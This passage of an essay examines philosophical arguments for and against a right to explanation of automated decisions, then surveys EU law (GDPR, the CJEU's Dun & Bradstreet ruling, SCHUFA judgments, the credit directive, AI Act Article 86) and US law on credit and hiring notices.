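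Blum's refusal can illustrate each complaint. If the cause is someone else's default, she can find it in a copy of her credit file without knowing how the model weighs defaults. If thousands of interacting quantities produced her score, any accurate explanation may be too complex for her to follow. And if she suspects the bank of treating couriers unfairly, an auditor with thousands of files can check this better than she can with one letter.

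Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable areas of policy based on social and natural science. Governments set vaccination schedules and interest rates using models few people understand, and hardly anyone claims a personal right to have those models explained. The objection is weaker against Vredenburgh, whose proposed right covers any institution of the relevant kind, but a broader right is also harder to honour.

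They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. The real disputes partly support both sides. A clearer letter might not have shown Ethel Jacobs that the software had misclassified her, and the Houston teachers needed a way to check their scores more than they needed another reason. The Dutch parents, however, needed somebody to tell them which document was missing. An audit of the risk model would not have told them that, and there were too many such parents to call the problem rare.

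The fact that few people need an explanation is a weak argument against owing one to everyone. Most people never need a court to order their release from unlawful detention, but that is no reason to stop anyone from asking for such an order. An organisation also cannot easily limit explanations to the cases that need them, because it may be impossible to identify those cases without an explanation.

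The objection that other methods might work better is harder to answer, because Vredenburgh requires that a right protect the interest better than the alternatives do. If lenders could correct more wrongful refusals by spending the same money on checking their data, her test would count against a right to explanation, at least where its purpose is to correct mistakes.

### When the criteria have to be discovered

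Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation. To help people advocate for themselves, an explanation must be reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that others can check it independently. This is comparatively easy when the criteria are set in advance. If a benefits rule excludes people with savings above a fixed amount, the agency can state the amount and the claimant can produce a bank statement.

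In other settings, decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go. An employer filling a new kind of post may recognise the best candidate without being able to say exactly what sets her apart. If rejected candidates must be able to check the reason, the employer may fall back on degrees and years of experience, which are easy to verify but may be worse guides to performance. Cordasco and Véliz argue that the same conflict between accuracy and explanation arises with AI systems, so requiring explanations detailed enough to support self-advocacy would systematically make decisions worse. Those who lose out would include people subject to the decisions, such as reliable borrowers whom a less accurate model would refuse.

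Cordasco and Véliz accept that people may be entitled to thick explanations on other grounds, namely legality, fairness and trust. The Dutch and Australian governments cannot rely on their argument, because they were supposed to apply criteria already set out in law. It applies most directly to tasks such as predicting repayment or reoffending, where nobody knows beforehand exactly which facts matter. Even there, the loss of accuracy may sometimes be slight, as with the simple models that matched COMPAS.

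Vredenburgh could reply that her view lets organisations keep their most accurate model and explain its decisions with approximate rules. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but it may make the explanations unreliable. The rules may be true of most applicants but false of Blum, who would then receive a clear but misleading explanation. Vredenburgh expects free experts to handle many of these difficult cases, but by Cordasco and Véliz's standard, the experts would need something better to work from than the approximate rules.

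### Do people expect too much of machines?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer who turns Blum down can give a reason, but tiredness or a dislike of couriers may have influenced the decision without the officer noticing. Huang and Grote list Zerilli and colleagues among those who have raised the worry about a double standard. If a brief statement of reasons is enough from an official, demanding a full account of the mechanism from software seems arbitrary.

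One response is to hold algorithms and officials to the same standard and expect officials to do better. Vredenburgh mostly agrees, but adds that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because computer scientists have made algorithms easy to explain. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the explanations their methods produce.

Others, including Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, have argued that some situations call for greater transparency from algorithms than from people. Another argument for treating people and algorithms differently is that giving reasons can change how people behave. A loan officer who tells Blum that she refuses anyone with two recent defaults has a motive to refuse the next such applicant too, and her colleagues can hold her to that rule. When a program explains Blum's score, the explanation does not change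 how the model scores the next person.

Pamuk identifies further differences for counterfactual explanations from governments. Automation removes the official someone could have argued with, and the advice in these explanations is less likely to make sense to the person who has to follow it. When people do follow it, they reinforce the patterns the model relies on, which makes the system harder to reform. These seem to be good reasons for extra safeguards around software, but they do not show that Blum needs an explanation of how the model works internally.

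The dispute becomes easier to settle if the duty to explain applies to the decision, not the model. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) defends this approach. People can explain decisions they made with the help of an opaque system, as long as the system has not largely replaced their judgment and left them to check its outputs. A loan officer can explain her conclusion if she treated a risk score as one piece of evidence, but not if she merely approved whatever the software recommended.

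### The premises that divide the two sides

Vredenburgh accepts that explanations are sometimes too burdensome to provide, and Karlan and Kugelberg accept that they are sometimes indispensable. They disagree partly about how many wrong decisions explanations would expose that other checks would miss, which is an empirical question. They also disagree about how inaccurate an explanation can be before it stops being useful to the person who receives it.

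A third disagreement would remain even if the facts were settled. Someone who values explanations only because they help people catch errors or plan ahead can accept any replacement that does this better. Lazar also values them because he thinks power is illegitimate if the people subject to it cannot tell how others are using it. Huang and Grote hold that the public is entitled to an assurance that experts have found a model reliable, much as laypeople rely on scientific institutions. If a competent auditor certified the bank's model and published a one-page summary, someone who cares only about reducing errors might be satisfied, but Lazar would still want to know how Blum's fellow citizens could tell that the bank was using its power properly.

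## What must be explained under EU law?

If Teresa Blum lives in the European Union, she has some legal right to an explanation from her bank. How much the bank must explain depends on which of three laws applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers solely automated decisions, those in which no human has a meaningful part. A consumer credit directive, applicable since 20 November 2026, also covers lenders whose employees make the final decision. The AI Act adds a right for people affected by certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, though it is unclear when they can start using it.

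### The GDPR's provisions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the refusal of Blum's application probably qualifies if no employee seriously looked at her file. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

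The GDPR calls whoever determines why and how to process personal data the controller. If the controller relies on a contract or on consent for the decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards. Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, calls for a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

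Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making of the kind described in Article 22. The controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access.

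In Blum's case, the bank would have to supply this information when she filled in the online form. A credit agency that had collected her payment history from other companies would have to supply the same information under Article 14. After the bank refused her, she could send either of them a request under Article 15(1)(h), which covers automated decisions. That request would be the most useful to her, because there is no decision to ask about until the bank refuses her.

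### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR began to apply, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, wrote that it would effectively create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Someone could then find out which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant.

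Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with an article on the GDPR, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They separated explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a particular decision. The notices required by Articles 13 and 14 come before any decision, so they can only describe the system. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15 the same way because it repeats the wording of those articles and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it is also forward-looking.

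Recital 71 refers to an explanation of the decision, but Wachter and her colleagues pointed out that it is not binding. The drafting history supported them, since the European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the binding text and the final version left it in the preamble, apparently by choice. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed, and warned that even this applied only when the decision was solely automated.

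Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later that year that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training. They proposed judging it by what it enables that person to do. At a minimum, it should help them use their other rights under the GDPR. Blum has a right to contest the bank's decision, and a leaflet on credit scoring would not help her do so. Selbst and Powles also doubted that the distinction between the system and the decision could matter so much. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, anyone who fully understands it and knows Blum's data can work out why she got her score.

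The answer depended largely on whether judges would give more weight to the drafting history or to the purpose of the rules.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered this question in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian phone customer mentioned earlier, identified in the court papers as CK. The operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough.

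CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic it had used. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. That ruling was final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

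CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to give her the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. For example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 received the same value for age, the agency should tell her. It should also list the scores it had calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

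The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. This discrepancy gave the Viennese judges good reason to want the information checked. In 2022 they asked the CJEU what counts as meaningful information, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains trade secrets.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The judges relied heavily on the right's purpose, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information must be good enough to let them do so. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The judges also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which gave the recital considerable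 influence even though it is not binding.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. A general description of how credit agencies work would not meet this standard. The approximate rules that Vredenburgh would accept might not meet it either if they were true of most applicants but did not describe what happened to Blum. The CJEU added that a complex calculation does not relieve the controller of its duty, so a bank that buys or builds a model nobody can explain takes a legal risk.

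Sending CK the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not have been enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. This requirement stops an agency from answering a layperson with pages of mathematics, but it also weakens the expert's proposal, which included the formula among the things CK should receive. The judges approvingly quoted European guidelines under which a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

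The judges suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary published on a blog about European consumer law, presents this information as something the controller must provide. The judgment says only that the Viennese court "could, inter alia," accept such an explanation, which leaves room for others.

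A counterfactual would tell Blum most if it referred to the entry that counted against her. If the agency wrote that she would have passed without the two recent defaults, she would learn that it thought she had two. If it wrote only that she would have passed with another €400 of monthly income, she might look for extra shifts and never find out about the defaults. The judgment reduces this risk by requiring that the person be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says she must also be able to understand how the agency used them. That sounds more demanding than the corresponding sentence in the judgment, but the press release is not binding.

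### Checking the explanation and protecting secrets

The Viennese court had worried that a controller could provide false information. The CJEU answered that CK can use her ordinary right of access to check whether the agency's data about her are correct. If the agency gave her a different credit profile from the one it sent the phone operator, she can demand the real one. The agency must also explain how it reached the real result and why this differs from what it told her.

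None of this lets CK confirm for herself that the explanation is true. She would need something like the expert's list, including other people's scores. The Houston teachers had a similar problem, since each teacher's score depended on everyone else's data. The CJEU did not give CK a way to rerun the calculation, but it did let someone else examine the basis for the explanation.

If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, the agency must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. That could presumably be very little, although the GDPR's preamble says these concerns should not lead to a refusal of all information.

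An Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules this out, because a member state cannot fix the outcome of a case-by-case assessment in advance. The agency therefore no longer makes the final decision on what is secret. The ruling gives people more than Eric Loomis got from Wisconsin's supreme court, which left Northpointe's secrecy intact. But it helps only people prepared to go to an authority or a court, and it depends on someone there being able to understand the material. The consumer-law commentary calls the judgment a first step, because consumers still cannot obtain the protected information directly.

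The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves national judges to decide the dispute, so it did not decide exactly what CK should receive. When it ruled, more than five years had passed since the decision she was trying to enforce.

### The SCHUFA judgments

German judges have since had to apply these principles to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, which holds data on almost every adult in Germany. SCHUFA puts the number at about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). Its scores can affect whether someone gets a loan, a phone contract or a flat.

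In 2014, under older German law, the Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret, including how it weighted the data. A decade later, according to slides by Blasek (2025) for a German law conference, people received a lot of general information and the broad method, for example that SCHUFA used logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for estimating probabilities. They did not learn which details went into their own score or how much each one counted.

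Four people took SCHUFA to court over this. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter with the data it held on them and the scores it had sent to businesses during the previous twelve months. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, notes that tables in the letters also gave the estimated probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, credit activity over the last year and length of credit history. A claimant might learn that her recent credit activity looked risky and her payment record looked good, but not how much each counted towards her score.

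The Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely sided with the claimants in October 2025. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA. ntv reported in *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) that the Dresden court must now hear all four cases again. Hesse (2026) pointed out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA does not have to give the claimants anything more for now.

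SCHUFA won the appeals, but the written reasons are much less favourable to it than the result. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) examined all four judgments, whose legal reasoning is almost identical. If the score was the real reason a business turned a customer away, SCHUFA must tell that customer what rating it gave each type of data and how much each rating counted. It cannot refuse merely by saying that this would reveal a protected algorithm. The claimants' tables did not show how the ratings combined, so the reasons support much of what they wanted. They must still reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

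The main obstacle is that condition. The CJEU held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be a solely automated decision when the recipient draws heavily on it. The Dresden court now has to determine, for each score, whether the recipient did so. A bank that used the score as one consideration among many would not meet the condition, while a shop that turned away everyone below a certain score probably would.

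Consumers had found it almost impossible to prove that a score caused a rejection, since they cannot see how the bank decides. Some German courts had put the burden of proof on them anyway, reasoning that the credit agency cannot see this either. The Federal Court of Justice criticised six higher regional courts by name for asking too much. Under its solution, judges may presume that the score was the cause if the business turns the person down immediately after SCHUFA sends it. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this to lightning and thunder. Hubrig criticises the judgments in other respects but considers this a real improvement.

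Blum could use the same presumption. Her bank declined her within a minute of checking her credit, which makes a careful human review unlikely. Someone whose landlord chose another tenant three weeks after a credit check would find the presumption harder to use.

### The base score

SCHUFA may not have to explain its "base score", the figure that consumers usually know best. Besides the scores it sends to businesses, the company calculated this score for people who asked about themselves, and expressed it as a percentage with a theoretical maximum of 100%. According to Rijo, the judges questioned whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the base score at all.

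Their doubt makes sense given the link between Articles 15 and 22. No bank receives the base score, so a bank can hardly have refused anybody because of it. If the right under Article 15 depends on an automated decision under Article 22, it seems not to cover a score that no business uses for decisions.

A person's base score is easy to confuse with the scores that businesses receive. Blasek gives an example in which a base score of 99.62% accompanies scores of 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks, 9988 for mail-order and online shops, and 9986 for physical shops. Someone with a high base score might reasonably think that SCHUFA had nothing to do with a refused loan, though the bank had received a different score. Dun & Bradstreet's account of CK's credit standing similarly contradicted the assessment that the phone operator had used to refuse her, and she needed an explanation of that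 assessment. Under the German judgments, a claimant likewise has to ask about a score that a business received.

### Must something bad happen first?

Hubrig objects that people can now learn how SCHUFA weights their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that this turns a tool for controlling one's own data into a way of limiting damage. Lazar would probably share the concern, since he thinks citizens should be able to check how others use power even when they have suffered no harm themselves.

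The GDPR's wording gives this objection some support. Controllers owe meaningful information "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which could mean that they sometimes owe it in other cases too. Articles 13 and 14 also require information before any refusal. But the CJEU recognised the right because people need an explanation to contest a decision, and someone who has only received a score has no decision to contest. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), now treats it as settled that Article 15(1)(h) applies only if there is an Article 22 decision. It accepts that a third party, such as a bank that has received the credit report, can make that decision, as long as the automated result played a decisive role.

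The four cases also concern a scoring model that SCHUFA began replacing in spring 2026. The company presents the new score, which uses twelve criteria, as more transparent. By June, vzbv was reporting complaints that it was hard to understand. But the judges' reasoning does not depend on the old formula, so it should apply to the new score and to other credit agencies.

Germany has also added its own rule on scoring, Section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had welcomed the attempt to create legal certainty after the CJEU's 2023 ruling but thought the draft failed to do so. One of its main complaints was that the draft banned the use of address data without exception. Such a ban limits what may go into a score, so it protects people who would never think to ask for an explanation.

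### The right to an explanation of a credit assessment

For most consumer loans, a borrower no longer has to show that the decision was solely automated. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives borrowers a right to an explanation whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The right therefore applies even when software produces a score and a bank employee makes the decision. Under the GDPR, that employee's involvement could defeat Blum's claim.

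The directive calls this right human intervention. Consumers may ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. They may also give the lender their own view and ask it to review the assessment and the loan decision. The directive's preamble adds that the explanation should include the main variables.

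An employee who only reads the risk score back to Blum would hardly satisfy these requirements. The duty to explain falls on the lender even if it bought the score from a vendor, so her bank could not just refer her to the vendor. The bank would need enough information from the vendor to explain the score's part in the refusal, and a sensible bank would require this information in the purchase contract. The vendor or credit agency may separately owe her an explanation under the GDPR if the bank relied heavily on its score.

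The review is valuable because the applicant also gets an explanation. Suppose the bank tells Blum that it refused the loan because of two recent defaults, and she shows that they belong to a woman with a similar name. She can ask the bank to assess her again and reconsider the loan. She has no right to the loan, and the bank may refuse it again for a good reason.

The directive generally excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000, and it protects people only when they borrow for purposes outside their trade, business or profession. Blum is an employee, but her bank might argue that she is not acting as a consumer because she wants the van for her work as a courier. The right also does not cover decisions about flats, jobs or phone contracts without a credit element, so it might not have helped CK.

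Member states also have to write a directive into national law, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly. People generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private bank. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), countries had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025. The German parliament's legal affairs committee issued that report almost five months after the deadline. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, so anyone refused credit before then may have to rely on the GDPR.

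### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act extends the idea beyond credit. *Article 86*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The annex includes software for recruitment, education, public benefits, creditworthiness, policing and migration. Article 86 excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, such as the management of electricity supplies.

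As under the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Their belief seems to be enough, which would make this condition easy to meet. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so an employer would owe an explanation even if a recruiter had read the software's recommendation and then made up her own mind.

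The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that software ranked her 84th out of 120, that the recruiter interviewed only the first 20, and that the ranking gave particular weight to recent experience. It is less clear whether she could find out why the software ranked her 84th. The system's "role" could mean only its place in the process, but the "main elements" of the decision might include the factors behind the ranking if the recruiter simply adopted it.

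Article 86 does not give people a right to a human review or a new decision. A person who learns of a mistake has to challenge it under another law, such as the GDPR or a ban on discrimination.

The three rights differ most in what brings them into play.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) with Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
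| **Who must explain** | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
| **Content** | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| **Exceptions** | An authority or court may limit access to protect secrets or other people's data; legislators may add proportionate restrictions | Loans outside the directive, including most mortgages and loans above €100,000 | Critical infrastructure; restrictions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already provides the right |
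| **Challenge** | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | A chance to respond and a review by the lender | None in the article itself |

Under the last exception, in the third paragraph of Article 86, the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. If Blum's bank refuses her without any real human involvement, she should look to the GDPR first. If an employee takes part, the Consumer Credit Directive covers her. In either case, Article 86 would matter only if it offered something the other law did not, such as a fuller account of how the bank combined the score with its employee's judgment.

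Article 86 is likely to matter more outside consumer credit. A rejected job applicant cannot use the credit directive, and Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover her if a recruiter was involved in the decision. The same is often true of someone whose benefits were cut by a caseworker who had read a risk score. Without Article 86, they might have no right under these laws to be told what part the software played.

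### When Article 86 starts to apply

The Future of Life Institute gives 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, as the starting date for Article 86. But shortly before then, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the institute's copy, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

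Whether this delay applies to Article 86 is open to argument. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the omnibus delayed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of the companies that build or use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the remedies. If only the Chapter III rules are delayed until December 2027, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026.

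However, the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Chapter III. An employer could argue that until this rule applies, its recruitment software is not legally high-risk and Article 86 does not cover it. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, is consistent with this reading. It describes the delay as covering the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems, though it does not mention Article 86.

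The employer's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a deployer would have to explain decisions made with a category of system that the law did not yet recognise. Chapter III requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system has played a part in a decision about them, and vendors to give deployers information that helps them interpret the system's output. If those duties have not begun, a job applicant may not know to ask for an explanation, and the employer may not have the information to give one. Anyone rejected before December 2027 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

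### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission's package of November 2025 also included a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would replace this with a statement of when organisations may take such decisions. They would still be allowed only when necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

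That change would help Blum's bank. At present she can argue that the bank did not need to automate her refusal, because an employee could have read her application in ten minutes. This argument would fail under the proposal. She would keep her right to an explanation, since it comes from Article 15, and the bank would still have to let her contest the decision.

Another proposed amendment could affect her request more directly. It would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might accuse Blum of using the GDPR merely to prepare a dispute over a loan. She would have a good reply, because the CJEU recognised the right to an explanation so that people could contest automated decisions, but she might have to make that argument in court.

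The omnibus adopted in July 2026 made neither change. It amended the AI Act and two other regulations, on civil aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. Article 22 will therefore keep its existing wording unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments pass the separate proposal.

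## What must be explained under the law of the United States and other countries?

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, decades before the debate over a right to explanation in the GDPR. If Teresa Blum lived in Ohio, she could find out her bank's main reasons for refusing her credit, whether software, an employee or both had made the decision. A rejected job applicant in the same state would usually have no such right, because federal duties to explain cover only certain decisions and kinds of data. Colorado and California are about to require explanations in more cases.

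### Adverse action notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for their decisions. Legislators expected this requirement to make discrimination harder and to help applicants learn how to improve their chances or notice a mistake.

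The duty to give reasons under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, meaning anyone who regularly takes part in deciding whether to lend or on what terms. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a creditor must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it takes adverse action, it must also send its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account and cutting one customer's credit limit. It doesn't include offering worse terms that the applicant accepts, so someone who agrees to a higher interest rate may never get reasons under this Act.

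The Act covers business loans as well as personal ones, so Blum's bank could not avoid the duty by arguing that she wanted the van for work. That argument might succeed under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive.

A creditor must give the "principal reasons" for its action. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the creditor's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary to the regulation says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, but that the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. The reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor "actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the creditor has to tell her so rather than give a reason that sounds more sensible, even if she cannot see what the car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

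*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that both the wording of these rules and the purposes of the legislation require the stated reasons to reflect what the model did. However, Regulation B lets creditors choose how to select the principal reasons, and different methods can produce different lists.

The notice can also be very short. According to the commentary, a creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Blum's notice might therefore mention her payment history without mentioning two defaults. That is much less than the EU's Court of Justice required for CK, although the words "payment history" would still puzzle a person who had always paid on time.

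An applicant who doesn't get a proper notice can sue for her losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and her lawyer's fees.

### The withdrawn circulars

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the CFPB's view, a lender could not defend itself by saying that it was unable to explain its own model. The CFPB also warned lenders that used post-hoc explanations to check their accuracy, which might be impossible for some models.

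A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form that the CFPB publishes with Regulation B. The form lists common reasons, and many lenders had come to just pick from it. The CFPB objected that the closest item on the list might be too vague or wrong. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the lender would probably break the rules by telling her that her income was insufficient. A lender that cut a credit limit because of particular purchases would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

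The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It said it wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. This was a general policy, and the agency did not find that these two circulars had misread the law.

The withdrawal left the duty in place because the circulars had not created it. The requirement for specific reasons is in the Act, which only Congress can repeal, and the rule about factors actually scored is in the official commentary. Lenders no longer have a clear warning that the agency will apply the duty to complex models. Applicants can still make the same argument in court, but they can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current position.

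In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B that would end liability for neutral policies with unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The proposal would not change the notice rules, but ending liability for unequal effects would make some notices less useful, because an applicant who learned that a neutral-looking factor had counted against her would have fewer grounds to sue.

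### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 mainly regulates the information behind a decision. It covers consumer reports, which outside agencies supply about a person for decisions on credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. A lender that refuses credit even partly because of such a report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it.

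Those factors can differ from the lender's principal reasons. The defaults might have been the main thing lowering Blum's credit score, while the bank refused her mainly because of her income, which ordinary US credit reports don't include. She would need both lists to know what to dispute and what to discuss with the bank.

For the defaults, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would probably help her most. The free report would show which company had reported them. The agency would normally have 30 days to investigate and would have to correct or delete anything it could not verify. However, the bank would not have to reconsider her application.

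Job applicants get an earlier warning. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain a consumer report on her. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she has a chance to object. But it does not have to give its reasons for rejecting her.

### The Eightfold suit

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a California state court to obtain these protections. Eightfold sells hiring software to large employers. According to the complaint, it gathers information about applicants, rates each one's likely fit for the job from zero to five, and lets employers discard people with low ratings before anyone reads their applications. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the ratings are consumer reports and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. They also rely on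 a similar California law.

The dispute depends partly on where the information comes from. A company looks much like a credit agency if it collects details about people from many sources and sells an assessment of them, but more like a supplier of office software if it only processes an employer's own application forms. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information that candidates have chosen to share or its customers provide.

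The CFPB had supported a broad reading in October 2024, when it warned employers in a circular that algorithmic scores from outside companies could be consumer reports. It withdrew that circular, along with others, in May 2025.

Unlike the plaintiffs in the discrimination claims against Workday, Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to show that the software is biased. If they are right, applicants could see what information Eightfold holds about them and correct it. Applicants would still not learn why they received a two and not a four, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people access to information but does not require a full account of how it was evaluated.

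### What Colorado will require

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026, will cover many decisions that neither federal act covers. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with large exceptions.

Colorado's new law replaces a 2024 law on AI and discrimination that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, legislators dropped compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and a duty of reasonable care. The new law therefore leaves more of the work of finding mistakes to the people harmed by them. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had challenged the 2024 law in federal court. The National Law Review reports that xAI and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause in enforcement,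 which the court granted on 27 April 2026.

The duties apply when software "materially influences" a decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law can still apply when an employee makes the final decision.

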